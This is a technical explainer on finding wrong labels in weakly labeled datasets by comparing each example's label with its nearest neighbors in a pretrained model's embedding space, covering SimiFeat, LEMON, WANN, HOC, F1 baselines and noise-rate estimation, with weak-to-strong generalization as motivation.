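# Judging Weak Labels by Their Neighbors in a Strong Model's Embedding Space

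## Weak labels, embeddings and the assumption that neighbors share a label

Label-error detection is the search for wrong labels in a dataset. A label might be "cat" for a photograph, "positive" for a product review, or a mark showing which of two chatbot replies is better. Companies and researchers who train machine-learning models on such data usually lack the money or time to have an expert check every label. One family of methods instead compares each example with similar ones. A large model, already trained on a lot of other data, turns each example into a list of numbers, and a label is suspect when the examples with the most similar numbers have a different label.

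Such checks matter most for weak labels, meaning labels from a source that is often wrong, such as a smaller model, a paid crowd worker or an automatic rater. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reports of 8.0% to 38.5% wrong labels in real-world datasets. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2022) used crowd labels as test material, and about 16% of them were wrong for CIFAR-10 and about 40% for CIFAR-100. Song and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which deep networks fitted an entire training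 set at any proportion of wrong labels and then did badly on new data.

Calculating those error rates requires the correct labels, which researchers call the ground truth. CIFAR has them, but Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images with unreliable labels, does not. Zhu, Dong and Liu therefore could not count how many errors their method found in Clothing1M. Instead, they removed the suspect images, trained a classifier on the rest and checked whether its accuracy improved. Ground truth is usually missing because it is expensive to collect, and some labels are hard even for specialists. A less familiar reason is that people may be unable to judge the thing being labeled at all.

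### Training a strong model on weak labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, examines that last case. Developers mainly steer today's language models by having people rate the models' outputs and reinforcing what the raters like. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human rater could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, and so would be a weak source of labels for a stronger model.

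No such model was available to experiment on, so they built an analogy out of a small model and a large one. First they finetune a small pretrained model, which means continuing its training on one particular task, with true labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on held-out examples become the weak labels. Then they finetune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. Finally they finetune another copy of the large model on the true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when its training labels are correct.

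The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares these accuracies:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of test questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 82%. The student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means that the wrong labels did no harm, and a negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, scores exactly 0, even though the training objective rewards that imitation.

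Burns and colleagues argue that a student can do better than its weak labels because a strong pretrained model should already have good representations of the task. On this view, a model that can write complicated code should already represent whether a piece of code follows the instructions. The weak labels then only have to point to a distinction that the model represents before finetuning. Checking labels by their neighbors relies on the same assumption, since similar examples can only expose a wrong label if the strong model's measure of similarity reflects the concept being labeled.

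In their experiments, the much larger GPT-4, trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered far less when the task was to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. They also warn that their setup may overstate how well the method works. The pretraining text comes from humans, so a model has already seen human-level answers to many of these tasks, whereas knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to draw out.

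More recent PGR figures are much higher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97 in five days. But the agents could submit unlimited predictions to a server that used the true labels to compute and return the PGR. Nobody would have that feedback in the situation the experiment is meant to imitate. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the best methods to a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

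### From an example to its nearest neighbors

An embedding is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a model assigns to an example. A neural network computes in layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. To embed a photograph, a researcher feeds it through the network and keeps the output of a chosen layer. In an image classifier, this is commonly the last layer before the part that picks a class. A language model produces a separate vector for every word or word fragment, so to get one vector per text, the researcher keeps the vector at the final position or averages over all positions. EleutherAI took its vectors from layer 16 of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model. The weights stay frozen throughout, so the model is not trained on the doubtful labels and their errors cannot affect the embedding.

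Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a common measure of how alike two of them are is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so only direction affects the result. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as (3, 4) but points the same way, so its similarity to (3, 4) is 1. Vectors at right angles have similarity 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions have similarity −1.

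An example's nearest neighbor is the other example in the dataset with the most similar embedding. Its k nearest neighbors, or k-NN, are the k most similar ones. Zhu, Dong and Liu use k = 10. If a review is labeled "negative" but nine of its ten nearest neighbors are labeled "positive", somebody should look at that review again.

### How labels go wrong

Whether the neighbors' labels can be trusted depends on how errors are distributed in the data. The simplest measure is the noise rate η, the share of labels that are wrong. It can refer to a whole dataset, one class or one region of the embedding space, and these rates can differ widely. A dataset with 10% wrong labels overall may contain a region where 60% are wrong.

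More detail comes from the transition matrix T, a table whose entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i ends up with the recorded label j. Here is an invented one for three animals:

| True class | Recorded "dog" | Recorded "cat" | Recorded "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Cat | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Fish | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the chance of a correct label. The noise rate here is 30% in every class, but a dog is fourteen times as likely to be labeled "cat" as "fish". Song and colleagues call this asymmetric noise, meaning that the errors depend on the true class. Under symmetric noise, every wrong label would be equally likely, so all the off-diagonal entries would be 0.15.

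In both cases, every image of a dog is equally likely to be mislabeled. Real labelers make more mistakes on a blurred dog seen from behind than on a clear portrait. Noise is instance-dependent when the chance of error varies with the example itself, so that each example x has, in effect, its own transition matrix T(x). *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* lists several ways researchers have simulated this kind of noise: making errors more frequent near the boundary between two classes, letting parts of an image determine the mistakes, or giving different subgroups different noise rates.

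Weak models produce errors of this last type, which Burns and colleagues consider much harder to deal with than uniform noise. They are also harder for a neighbor check to catch. Symmetric noise is random, so a mislabeled dog usually has correctly labeled dogs as neighbors. But a weak model that misreads sarcasm will mislabel one sarcastic review after another, and those reviews may well be each other's neighbors.

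### Clusterability

Zhu, Dong and Liu formalize the assumption that neighbors share a label. A dataset satisfies (k, δ_k) label clusterability if, for every example, the example and its k nearest neighbors all belong to the same true class with probability at least 1 − δ_k. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) had earlier introduced the strict version with δ_k = 0, in which no neighborhood is mixed, and required it only for k = 2.

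A class can form several separate clusters and still meet this condition. Photographs of dogs on grass and dogs in snow may lie far apart, as long as neither group is mixed with photographs of other classes. The condition also does not require knowing which class a neighborhood belongs to.

In another respect the condition is strict, because a single neighbor from another class violates it. Suppose each of ten neighbors shares the example's true class with probability 0.95, independently of the others. All ten do so with probability 0.95^10, about 0.60, so δ_10 is about 0.40 even though most neighborhoods have at most one neighbor from another class. A larger k makes the condition harder to meet, but it also gives a vote more labels to average over. A high δ_k is therefore a warning, but the majority can still be right in many mixed neighborhoods.

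Clusterability concerns only true labels. Ten neighbors can share a true class and still all carry the same wrong label if the labeler makes the same mistake on each. A user without true labels also cannot compute δ_k. The published values come from benchmarks where the true labels are known.

Zhu, Dong and Liu name two sources of failure that call for different remedies. The first is that the input does not always determine the label. "Well, that was certainly a film" could come from a pleased reviewer or an irritated one, and reasonable people disagree about which of two decent chatbot replies is better. In such cases, P(Y = i | X = x) is strictly between 0 and 1 for some class i, where X is the input and Y the true label. A better embedding model cannot fix this, because the input lacks the information needed to determine the label.

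The other failure is in the embedding, which may group examples by something other than the label even when the label is well defined. For example, two worked solutions to the same algebra problem might be identical except for a dropped minus sign that makes one of them wrong. An embedding that mostly reflects topic and wording will place them close together. A different model, or a different layer of the same model, may help here.

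An embedding can fit the labels at hand very poorly, as a measurement by Zhu, Dong and Liu shows. They took an image network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, froze its weights, and used it to embed both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An image and its ten neighbors all belonged to the same class 99.41% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 0.22% of the time on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is more instructive, because the CIFAR-10 figure is inflated by the network having memorized those images with their labels.

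In practice, ambiguous examples and poor embeddings are hard to tell apart. *Beyond Images* (2022), a paper on tasks whose features are poorer than those of images, observes that the condition P(Y = i | X = x) = 1, where X is the feature vector, is hard to satisfy when features are of low quality. If an embedding of a page of algebra loses a minus sign, the label is uncertain given the embedding even though it was certain given the page. An ambiguous review and a badly embedded proof therefore look the same in the embedding space, and distinguishing them requires reading the example or using a second embedding model.

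### Measuring a detector, and what flagging everything scores

When the truth is known, researchers grade a detector by the labels it flags as wrong. Precision is the share of flagged labels that really are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 300 labels, 240 of which are wrong. Its precision is 240/300 = 0.80, its recall is 240/400 = 0.60, and its F1 is 0.69. F1 depends heavily on whether the detector is graded on finding wrong labels or correct ones. Zhu, Dong and Liu give the example of a dataset with 20% wrong labels and a detector that reports no errors. Its F1 is 0 for finding wrong labels and about 0.89 for finding correct ones.

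An F1 of 0.69 sounds respectable until one asks what a useless detector would get. Let it flag every label in the dataset. It misses nothing, so recall is 1, and the share of flagged labels that are wrong is simply the noise rate, so precision is η. Putting these into the formula gives

F1 = 2η / (1 + η)

At 40% noise that is 0.8/1.4, or 0.57. The baseline climbs quickly with the noise rate:

| Noise rate η | F1 from flagging everything |
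|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 |

Zhu, Dong and Liu tested at these noise rates, so an F1 of 0.75 is a strong result on their crowd-labeled CIFAR-10 but no better than flagging every label as wrong on data with 60% symmetric noise.

Flagging everything is also the hardest uninformed strategy to beat. Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, show that a detector that flags at random gets a higher F1 the more it flags, up to 100%. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that when a detector gives every example the same score, flagging them all maximizes expected F1. Flach and Kull's analysis also implies that any detector whose precision or recall is below η loses to this baseline. At 40% noise, for example, a detector that flags no correct labels but finds only 39% of the wrong ones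 has an F1 of 0.56, which is lower than the F1 from flagging the whole dataset.

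## Scoring a label by the vote of its neighbors

An embedding is a list of numbers and a label is the name of a class, so the two cannot be compared directly. Instead, the labels of nearby examples in the embedding space are counted as votes to guess an example's class, and the guess is compared with the recorded label. SimiFeat-V, the simpler of the two versions of Zhu and colleagues' detector SimiFeat, uses only this vote.

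### The vote, step by step

The procedure needs a dataset with its doubtful labels, a frozen pretrained model and a number k.

1. Run every example through the model and store its embedding.
2. For each example, find the k others with the most similar embeddings.
3. Count how many of those neighbors carry each label and divide by k. The result is the k-NN soft label, which has one entry per class.
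4. Take the class with the largest entry, choosing at random if there is a tie.
5. Flag the example's own label if it differs from that class.

Suppose a small model labels chatbot replies "harmful" or "safe", and it labels one reply "harmful". Of that reply's 10 nearest neighbors (k = 10), six are labeled "safe" and four "harmful", so its soft label is 0.6 for "safe" and 0.4 for "harmful". The larger entry is for "safe", which differs from the reply's label, so the detector flags the reply without using any true labels.

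Zhu and colleagues' derivation also counts the example's own label, for k + 1 votes in total. Here that makes the vote six to five against the label, so the reply is still flagged. If the neighbors had split five to five, the reply's own label would have broken the tie, and the reply would not have been flagged.

With more than two classes, a label can win the vote without a majority. If four of ten neighbors are labeled "safe", three "harmful" and three "unclear", "safe" wins with 40% of the votes, and the detector flags a reply labeled "harmful" even though most of its neighbors are not labeled "safe".

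The vote relies on clusterability, which makes the neighbors' true class the same as the example's, and on an assumption about the labeler. Zhu and colleagues assume that an example and its neighbors share one transition matrix, meaning that each kind of mistake is as likely on one of them as on another. They then treat the eleven labels as independent observations, so mistakes tend to be outvoted as long as the labeler gives the correct label more often than any other. A weak model breaks the independence assumption when it repeats mistakes on similar replies. Even when mistakes are independent, the vote is unreliable where the true class leads by only a little, as Zhu and colleagues note, because ten labels are a small sample. They therefore add a second version of SimiFeat, which ranks labels across the whole dataset.

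### Repeating the vote, and what it costs

SimiFeat runs the procedure 21 times. Before each round, it applies a random augmentation to every image, a small change such as cropping or mirroring that should not affect the class. This shifts the embeddings a little, so some of an example's ten nearest neighbors may change. The detector flags an example if more than half of the rounds (at least 11) flagged it, and the odd number of rounds rules out a tie.

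Repeating the vote reduces the influence of chance on which examples count as neighbors, but it does not correct the neighbors' labels, which are the same in every round. An image surrounded by wrongly labeled images will lose the vote in all 21 rounds. The input also has to vary between rounds. Photographs can be cropped, but there is no equally standard way to alter a chatbot reply without risking a change in whether it is harmful. If the text stays the same, a frozen model returns the same embedding every time, and the extra rounds change only how ties are randomly broken.

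Producing the embeddings takes most of the computing. A dataset of 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, requires 1.05 million forward passes through the model over 21 rounds. Training a network of the same size for 100 epochs, or passes over the data, would require 5 million, each followed by a backward pass that takes even more computing and is used to update the weights. The comparison is less favorable when the embedding model is much larger than the network someone would otherwise train.

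Finding the neighbors takes little compute for small datasets, but the compute grows with the square of the number of examples. There are 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 images and 500 billion among a million. For the million clothing images of Clothing1M, Zhu and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 batches of 32 images in each round, balanced across the recorded labels, and ran 600 rounds to cover the whole dataset. If the search for neighbors stays within the sample of 32,000, an image's ten nearest neighbors there are spread over roughly its 300 nearest in the full dataset, so they are less similar to it and clusterability is harder to satisfy.

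Alternatively, approximate search finds most of the true neighbors without comparing every pair. Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2024) recommend it for large datasets in *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*. They expect the effect on accuracy to be negligible because any distance between embeddings only approximates similarity.

### From Wilson's editing rule to a vote without training

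Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, trace the use of neighbors to clean a dataset to a 1972 paper by D. Wilson, who discarded training examples that were inconsistent with their three nearest neighbors. Wilson was studying nearest-neighbor classifiers, and this cleaned up the examples they used to make predictions.

Wilson's rule is only as good as the distance it uses. In a table of measurements, such as the petal and sepal lengths of flowers, the distance between two rows is a reasonable guide to how alike they are. The distance between the pixel values of two photographs is a poor guide, because moving a dog a few pixels to the left changes many of those values but barely changes how the picture looks to a person.

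Bahri and colleagues kept the vote but measured distance between a neural network's logits, the scores its last layer gives to each class before the network converts them into probabilities. In a ten-class problem, each example becomes a list of ten numbers. They first trained a preliminary network on the task, then removed the examples whose labels disagreed with the vote of their neighbors, and trained a new network on what remained. Their neighborhoods were much larger than SimiFeat's, with k = 50 for small tabular datasets and k = 500 for the rest.

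In Bahri and colleagues' method, the preliminary network's training labels depend on whether the user has any trusted labels. If the user has a small set of them, the method holds out 30% and trains two networks, one on the remaining trusted labels alone and one on those plus the doubtful labels. The preliminary network uses the training data of whichever network does better on the held-out labels. If there are no trusted labels, the preliminary network trains on the doubtful ones, and Bahri and colleagues report that its logits are still useful for finding errors in those labels.

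SimiFeat removes this training step. Its embeddings come from a model that has never seen the dataset's labels, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, or a network trained on images without labels. Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for the change. The first is that training a network to resist wrong labels involves settings such as when to stop, and the best values vary with the dataset and the kind of noise, so a user without true labels has little basis for choosing them.

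Their second reason is that deep networks memorize wrong labels. If a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat", training pushes up its "cat" score, which moves it toward the cats in the logit layer. Its new neighbors are labeled "cat", so they vote for the wrong label. Logits are especially vulnerable because training directly adjusts them to match the recorded labels. Memorization also undermines detectors that flag an example when the network is slow to learn it. Zhu and colleagues point out that a rare but correct example can be harder to learn than a common mistake, so such a detector may flag the rare example and miss the mistake.

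But training on the doubtful labels also helps by fitting the embedding to the task. Zhu and colleagues found this on Clothing1M, whose classes differ in fine details of clothing. With embeddings from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, a classifier trained on the filtered images reached a best test accuracy of 72.37%. When they first trained the embedding network on the noisy clothing labels for one short epoch of 32,000 images, accuracy rose to 73.64%, although the detector kept almost the same number of images. This brief training probably taught the network which details matter before it could memorize many individual errors. Avoiding training therefore removes the risk of memorization but makes the method depend on what the pretrained model already represents, which is a greater drawback for fine-grained tasks.

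### Giving some neighbors more weight than others

An equal vote ignores how close each neighbor is. SimiFeat's algorithm lets the user weight each vote by the neighbor's similarity to the example instead. In the earlier example, four neighbors agree with the reply's "harmful" label and six are labeled "safe". Suppose the four each have a similarity of 0.95 to the reply, and the six each have 0.60. The weighted totals are 4 × 0.95 = 3.80 for "harmful" and 6 × 0.60 = 3.60 for "safe", so the detector now keeps the label.

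The result is sensitive to small changes in similarity. If the six neighbors had similarities of 0.64 rather than 0.60, their total would have been 3.84 and the label would have been flagged again. Weights also make little difference when all the neighbors are about equally similar. A steeper rule can help, such as weighting by e^(−τd), where d is the distance (1 minus the similarity) and τ sets how quickly a neighbor's influence falls with distance.

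| How each neighbor counts | Total for "harmful" (4 neighbors) | Total for "safe" (6 neighbors) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4 | 6 | Flag |
| By similarity, at 0.95 and 0.60 | 3.80 | 3.60 | Keep |
| By similarity, at 0.95 and 0.85 | 3.80 | 5.10 | Flag |
| By e^(−10d), at the same 0.95 and 0.85 | 2.43 | 1.34 | Keep |

The last two rows use the same neighbors but give opposite results, and without true labels it is hard to know which weighting rule is right. Weighting also needs care when the labels come from a weak model. The most similar neighbors are the most likely to share the example's true class, but they are also the most likely to have been mislabeled for the same reason. If the four "harmful" replies at 0.95 are close paraphrases of the one under review, the weak model may have made the same mistake on all five.

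A second kind of weight depends on whether the neighbor's own label is trustworthy. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *LEMON*, developed a detector of this kind for datasets that pair images with captions. An ordinary vote is no use there, because two good captions for similar pictures will almost never be identical. LEMON replaces "same label or different label" with a distance between captions, and uses CLIP to embed images and captions in one space where the two can be compared. Its score for an image x with caption y is

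s = d_mm(x, y) + β·s_n + γ·s_m

A higher score means that the caption is more likely to be wrong. The first term, d_mm, is the distance between the image and its own caption. The second, s_n, looks at the images nearest to x and asks how far their captions are from y:

s_n = (1/k) Σ_j d(y, y_j) · e^(−τ₁·d(x, x_j)) · e^(−τ₂·d_mm(x_j, y_j))

Here x_j is the j-th nearest image and y_j its caption. The term s_m is computed in the other direction, by finding the captions nearest to y and measuring how far their images are from x. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a photograph of a train with the caption "This is a plane from the front view". Similar photographs have captions about trains, which are far from the plane caption, so s_n is high. Similar captions belong to photographs of planes, which are far from the train photograph, so s_m is high too.

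The first exponential reduces the influence of distant neighbors, as in the table above, and the second reduces the influence of neighbors whose own image and caption do not match. Zhang and colleagues suggest default values for users who have no trusted labels to tune with, namely k = 30, β = γ = 5, τ₁ = 0.1 and τ₂ = 5. At these values the first exponential has little effect. A neighbor at distance 0.05 gets a weight of 0.995, and one at distance 0.40 still gets 0.96. The second has a much stronger effect. A neighbor whose caption lies at distance 0.2 from its image gets a weight of 0.37, about seven times the 0.05 given to a neighbor whose caption lies at distance 0.6.

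LEMON divides by k, not by the sum of the weights, so if all of an image's neighbors have doubtful captions, s_n shrinks toward zero and the score depends mostly on how well the image matches its own caption. This is sensible because doubtful neighbors are no evidence either way, but a low score can then reflect a lack of usable neighbors.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, removing the two discounts lowered detection performance by only about 1%. The direct match between image and caption contributed most to performance, and the neighbors improved it further. They describe the neighbor vote of Bahri and colleagues as a special case of their formula. To get it, one drops s_m and both discounts, makes β so large that d_mm no longer matters, and counts each neighbor as 0 if it has the same label and 1 if it has a different one.

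### Flags and degrees of reliability

A yes/no flag discards the margin of the vote. The reply that lost its vote six to four gets the same flag as one that lost ten to nothing. SimiFeat's final majority vote also discards the share of its repeated rounds that raised a flag. A graded score keeps these differences, so a user can check the most suspicious labels first or give doubtful labels less weight without deleting them. Bahri and colleagues, whose filter keeps or drops each example, mention weighting examples by confidence as another way to use the same evidence.

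The simplest graded score is the share of neighbors that carry the example's own label, which is 0.4 for the reply above. WANN (Weighted Adaptive Nearest Neighbor), from Di Salvo and colleagues, instead scores a label by how large a neighborhood has to be before its vote matches that label. It checks the 11 nearest neighbors, then 13, 15 and so on up to 51, and sets the reliability score η to 1 divided by the first size at which the vote matches. If the vote never matches, η = 1/51.

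For example, suppose a reply is labeled "harmful" and so are five of its 11 nearest neighbors. The vote goes against the label. If the next two neighbors are also labeled "harmful", the label wins seven to six at 13 neighbors, and η = 1/13, or about 0.077. A label that already wins at 11 neighbors gets 1/11, about 0.091, and one that never wins gets about 0.020.

These scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.091 does not mean that a label has a 9% chance of being right. Labels with very different votes can also get the same score. A label that wins by 11 to 0 and one that wins by 6 to 5 both get 1/11, although the share of agreeing neighbors would clearly separate them. A label that first wins at 51 neighbors gets the same score as one that never wins.

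WANN was designed to classify new examples, and it uses η twice. It first finds the training example nearest to the new one and uses that training example's neighborhood size, so that more neighbors vote in doubtful areas. It then adds up the neighbors' η values for each label instead of counting the neighbors. For example, if the nearest training example has η = 1/11, 11 neighbors vote. Suppose seven are labeled "harmful" with η = 1/51 each, and four are labeled "safe" with η = 1/11 each. The totals are 0.14 for "harmful" and 0.36 for "safe", so "safe" wins although it has fewer neighbors.

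Di Salvo and colleagues compared this with the same method without the η weights. On a version of CIFAR-10 where about 40% of the crowd labels are wrong, the weights raised accuracy on test images from 95.31% to 97.21%. With the correct labels, the two methods were nearly equal, at 99.36% and 99.37%. The weights can lower accuracy when there is little noise. On a medical dataset with only 546 training images, they lowered accuracy from 76.92% to 75.00% with the original labels but raised it from 63.08% to 65.64% at 40% noise. These figures measure predictions for new images, so they show that η is useful as a weight but do not directly measure how many wrong labels it finds.

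WANN and LEMON both give less weight to neighbors that seem unreliable. LEMON checks whether a neighbor's caption fits its image, which is evidence from outside the neighborhood. WANN checks a neighbor's label against the labels around it. When a group of similar examples all carry the same wrong label, they support one another and all get a high η, so WANN's weighting strengthens the mistake.

Removing labels requires turning the graded score into a decision. In one part of their method, Di Salvo and colleagues drop every label with η = 1/51 before using the labels to compress the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues measure LEMON mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. AUROC needs no cutoff and is 0.5 for a score that carries no information. With the default settings, LEMON's AUROC was on average 1.6% lower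 than with settings tuned on trusted labels. Zhang and colleagues give no F1 for the default version, because F1 requires a cutoff and choosing one requires information that a user without trusted labels does not have.

Even the top of a ranking contains many correct labels. Zhang and colleagues ran LEMON on the validation and test images of four standard datasets without adding any errors, then inspected the 200 most suspicious labels in each by hand. Of these, 41% were wrong in Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, and 10% were wrong in CIFAR-10. They expect the false alarms to include legitimate but unusual examples, such as rare concepts, dialect phrases and images from minority groups, and they advise sending high-scoring examples to an expert instead of deleting them automatically. Automatic deletion also requires choosing a cutoff in the ranking, which depends on how many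 labels in the dataset are wrong.

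## Estimating how many labels are wrong from neighbors' disagreement

Suppose a small model labels one of two nearly identical chatbot replies "safe" and the other "harmful". If the replies share a true class, exactly one label is wrong, though we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. With thousands of pairs of nearly identical replies, we can use the share of pairs with different labels to estimate the noise rate without any true labels. That estimate can then set the cutoff in a ranking of suspicious labels.

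### Two classes and one error rate

Take two classes, let every label be wrong with probability e, and let mistakes on different examples be independent. Two neighbors with the same true class disagree when one label is wrong and the other is right. This can happen in two ways, each with probability e(1 − e), so the disagreement rate D is

D = 2e(1 − e)

If 32% of neighbor pairs disagree, e is either 0.2 or 0.8. Both values fit because swapping every label turns a labeler that is wrong 20% of the time into one that is wrong 80% of the time, and the same pairs disagree before and after the swap. More data cannot separate the two cases, so the user has to assume that most labels are right. The estimate is then

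e = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2

This estimate is much less stable when the labels are very noisy, because a small sampling error in D then becomes a large error in e. If D rises from 0.18 to 0.20, the estimate rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, but if D rises from 0.48 to 0.50, the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

### Neighbors from different classes

In practice some neighbors have different true labels. Let d be the share of neighbor pairs for which this is the case. Such a pair disagrees when both labels are right or both are wrong, which has probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). The overall disagreement rate becomes

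D = (1 − d)·2e(1 − e) + d·(1 − 2e(1 − e))

With e = 0.2 and d = 0.1, this is 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.356. A user who doesn't know d would put 0.356 into the earlier formula and estimate e as about 0.23 instead of 0.20. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

| True noise rate | Estimate when d = 0.1 | Estimate when d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
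| 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The bias is largest when the labels are good. With d = 0.1, the estimate is 5% wrong labels for a dataset with no errors, but it is almost right for a dataset with 40% wrong labels. If two classes are equally common and the embedding does not represent the distinction between them at all, d is 0.5 and the estimate is 50% however many labels are wrong.

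Repeated mistakes bias the estimate downward. Suppose a weak model is wrong on 20% of replies but tends to repeat its mistakes on similar replies, so that only 16% of neighbor pairs disagree instead of 32%. The estimate is then 0.09, less than half the true rate. Since one bias raises D and the other lowers it, the two can cancel and produce a plausible estimate, and we cannot tell from D alone whether this has happened.

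### Why pairs are not enough

Most labelers make some mistakes more often than others. In the two-class case, this leaves three unknowns: the true share of harmful replies, the chance that a harmful reply is labeled "safe", and the chance that a safe reply is labeled "harmful". Counting pairs of neighbors' labels cannot determine all three, as an example with two invented labelers shows. The example assumes that neighbors always share a true class.

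| | Labeler A | Labeler B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are truly harmful | 50% | 64% |
| Harmful replies labeled "safe" | 20% | 27.5% |
| Safe replies labeled "harmful" | 20% | 10% |
| All replies labeled "harmful" | 50% | 50% |
| Neighbor pairs with two "harmful" labels | 34% | 34% |
| Neighbor pairs that disagree | 32% | 32% |
| Neighbor triples with three "harmful" labels | 26.0% | 24.4% |

Labelers A and B produce identical pair counts, but they call for different action because 20% of A's "safe" labels are on harmful replies, compared with 35% of B's. The labelers can be distinguished only by using triples (a reply and its two nearest neighbors).

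*InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labeled data, reproduces a proof that two noisy labels for the same true class are consistent with more than one transition matrix, but three are enough to identify the matrix. Researchers who hire crowd workers can get three labels by asking three people to label each example. Most datasets have only one label per example, so the labels of two close neighbors are used as the other two.

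### The HOC estimator

In the 2021 paper that introduced clusterability, Zhu and colleagues turn this idea into an estimator for any number of classes, called HOC, for "high-order consensus". It estimates the transition matrix T and the true share p_i of each class i. If an example and its two nearest neighbors all belong to one true class, the probability that their labels are a, b and c is

P(a, b, c) = Σ_i p_i · T_ia · T_ib · T_ic

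For each possible true class i, the formula multiplies the chance of that class by the chance of each of the three labels given that class. The formula for pairs leaves out the last factor, and the one for single labels leaves out the last two. HOC searches for the T and p whose predicted frequencies best match the observed ones:

1. Draw a random sample of examples, find the two nearest neighbors of each, and record the three labels.
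2. Count how often each single label, each pair and each triple occurs.
3. Repeat with new samples and average the frequencies. For their main image experiments, Zhu and colleagues used 50 rounds of 15,000 examples.
4. Start with a T that has almost no errors and with equal class shares, and compute the frequencies these imply.
5. Adjust T and p by gradient descent, a method that improves a guess in small steps, until the implied frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones.

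Sampling reduces the overlap between triples. The theory requires the triples to be independent observations, but if two examples are each other's neighbors, their triples share labels. Finding the largest set of triples with no overlap would take too long, so random sampling approximates it.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the true T is the only solution when the frequencies are known exactly and several assumptions hold. Each example and its two nearest neighbors must share a true class. Given that class, the errors on the three labels must be independent and follow the same transition matrix. T must be invertible, which rules out, for example, a labeler that treats dogs and cats exactly alike. For every true class, the correct label must also be the most common one. Without this last assumption, any reordering of the classes would fit equally well, just as 0.2 and 0.8 both fit in the two-class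 case. Ten classes have about 3.6 million orderings. A weak model can violate the last assumption in a single class, for instance by labeling 60% of harmful replies "safe".

With a finite dataset, the frequencies are only estimates. In the simplified case where all wrong labels are equally likely, Zhu and colleagues show that the error in T shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. Earlier methods relied on anchor points, examples that almost certainly belong to a particular class, and had to train a model on the noisy labels to find them. Their error shrinks as the number of anchor points grows, but that number is often much smaller than N. HOC needs no anchor points, but it still has difficulty when there are many classes. Ten classes give 1,000 possible triples and 99 free unknowns, while a hundred classes give a million possible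 triples and 9,999 free unknowns, and CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images for estimating them.

### How far the estimates drift

The clusterability assumption rarely holds exactly. Zhu and colleagues measured how often an image and its two nearest neighbors shared a true class, using embeddings from networks they had trained until they almost memorized the noisy labels. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, about 89% of these triples shared a true class in CIFAR-10 and 84% in CIFAR-100. When 40% were wrong, about 80% and 68% did.

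They also consider neighbors that each have a small chance of belonging to another class. The estimate should then lie between the true T and a version of T that adds the mixing of classes to the labeler's errors. In the two-class case with e = 0.2 and d = 0.1, a neighbor's label differs from the example's true class with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the pair estimate of 0.23 does lie between 0.20 and 0.26.

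On CIFAR-10 with crowd labels, Zhu and colleagues report an error of 0.097 for HOC, measured by summing the absolute differences between the estimated and true entries in each row of T and averaging over the rows. Since each row of T sums to 1, the estimated noise rate of a class can be off by at most half of its row's summed difference, or about 5 percentage points on average. That is close enough for many purposes, but it is a sizeable fraction of the roughly 16% of labels that are wrong in this dataset.

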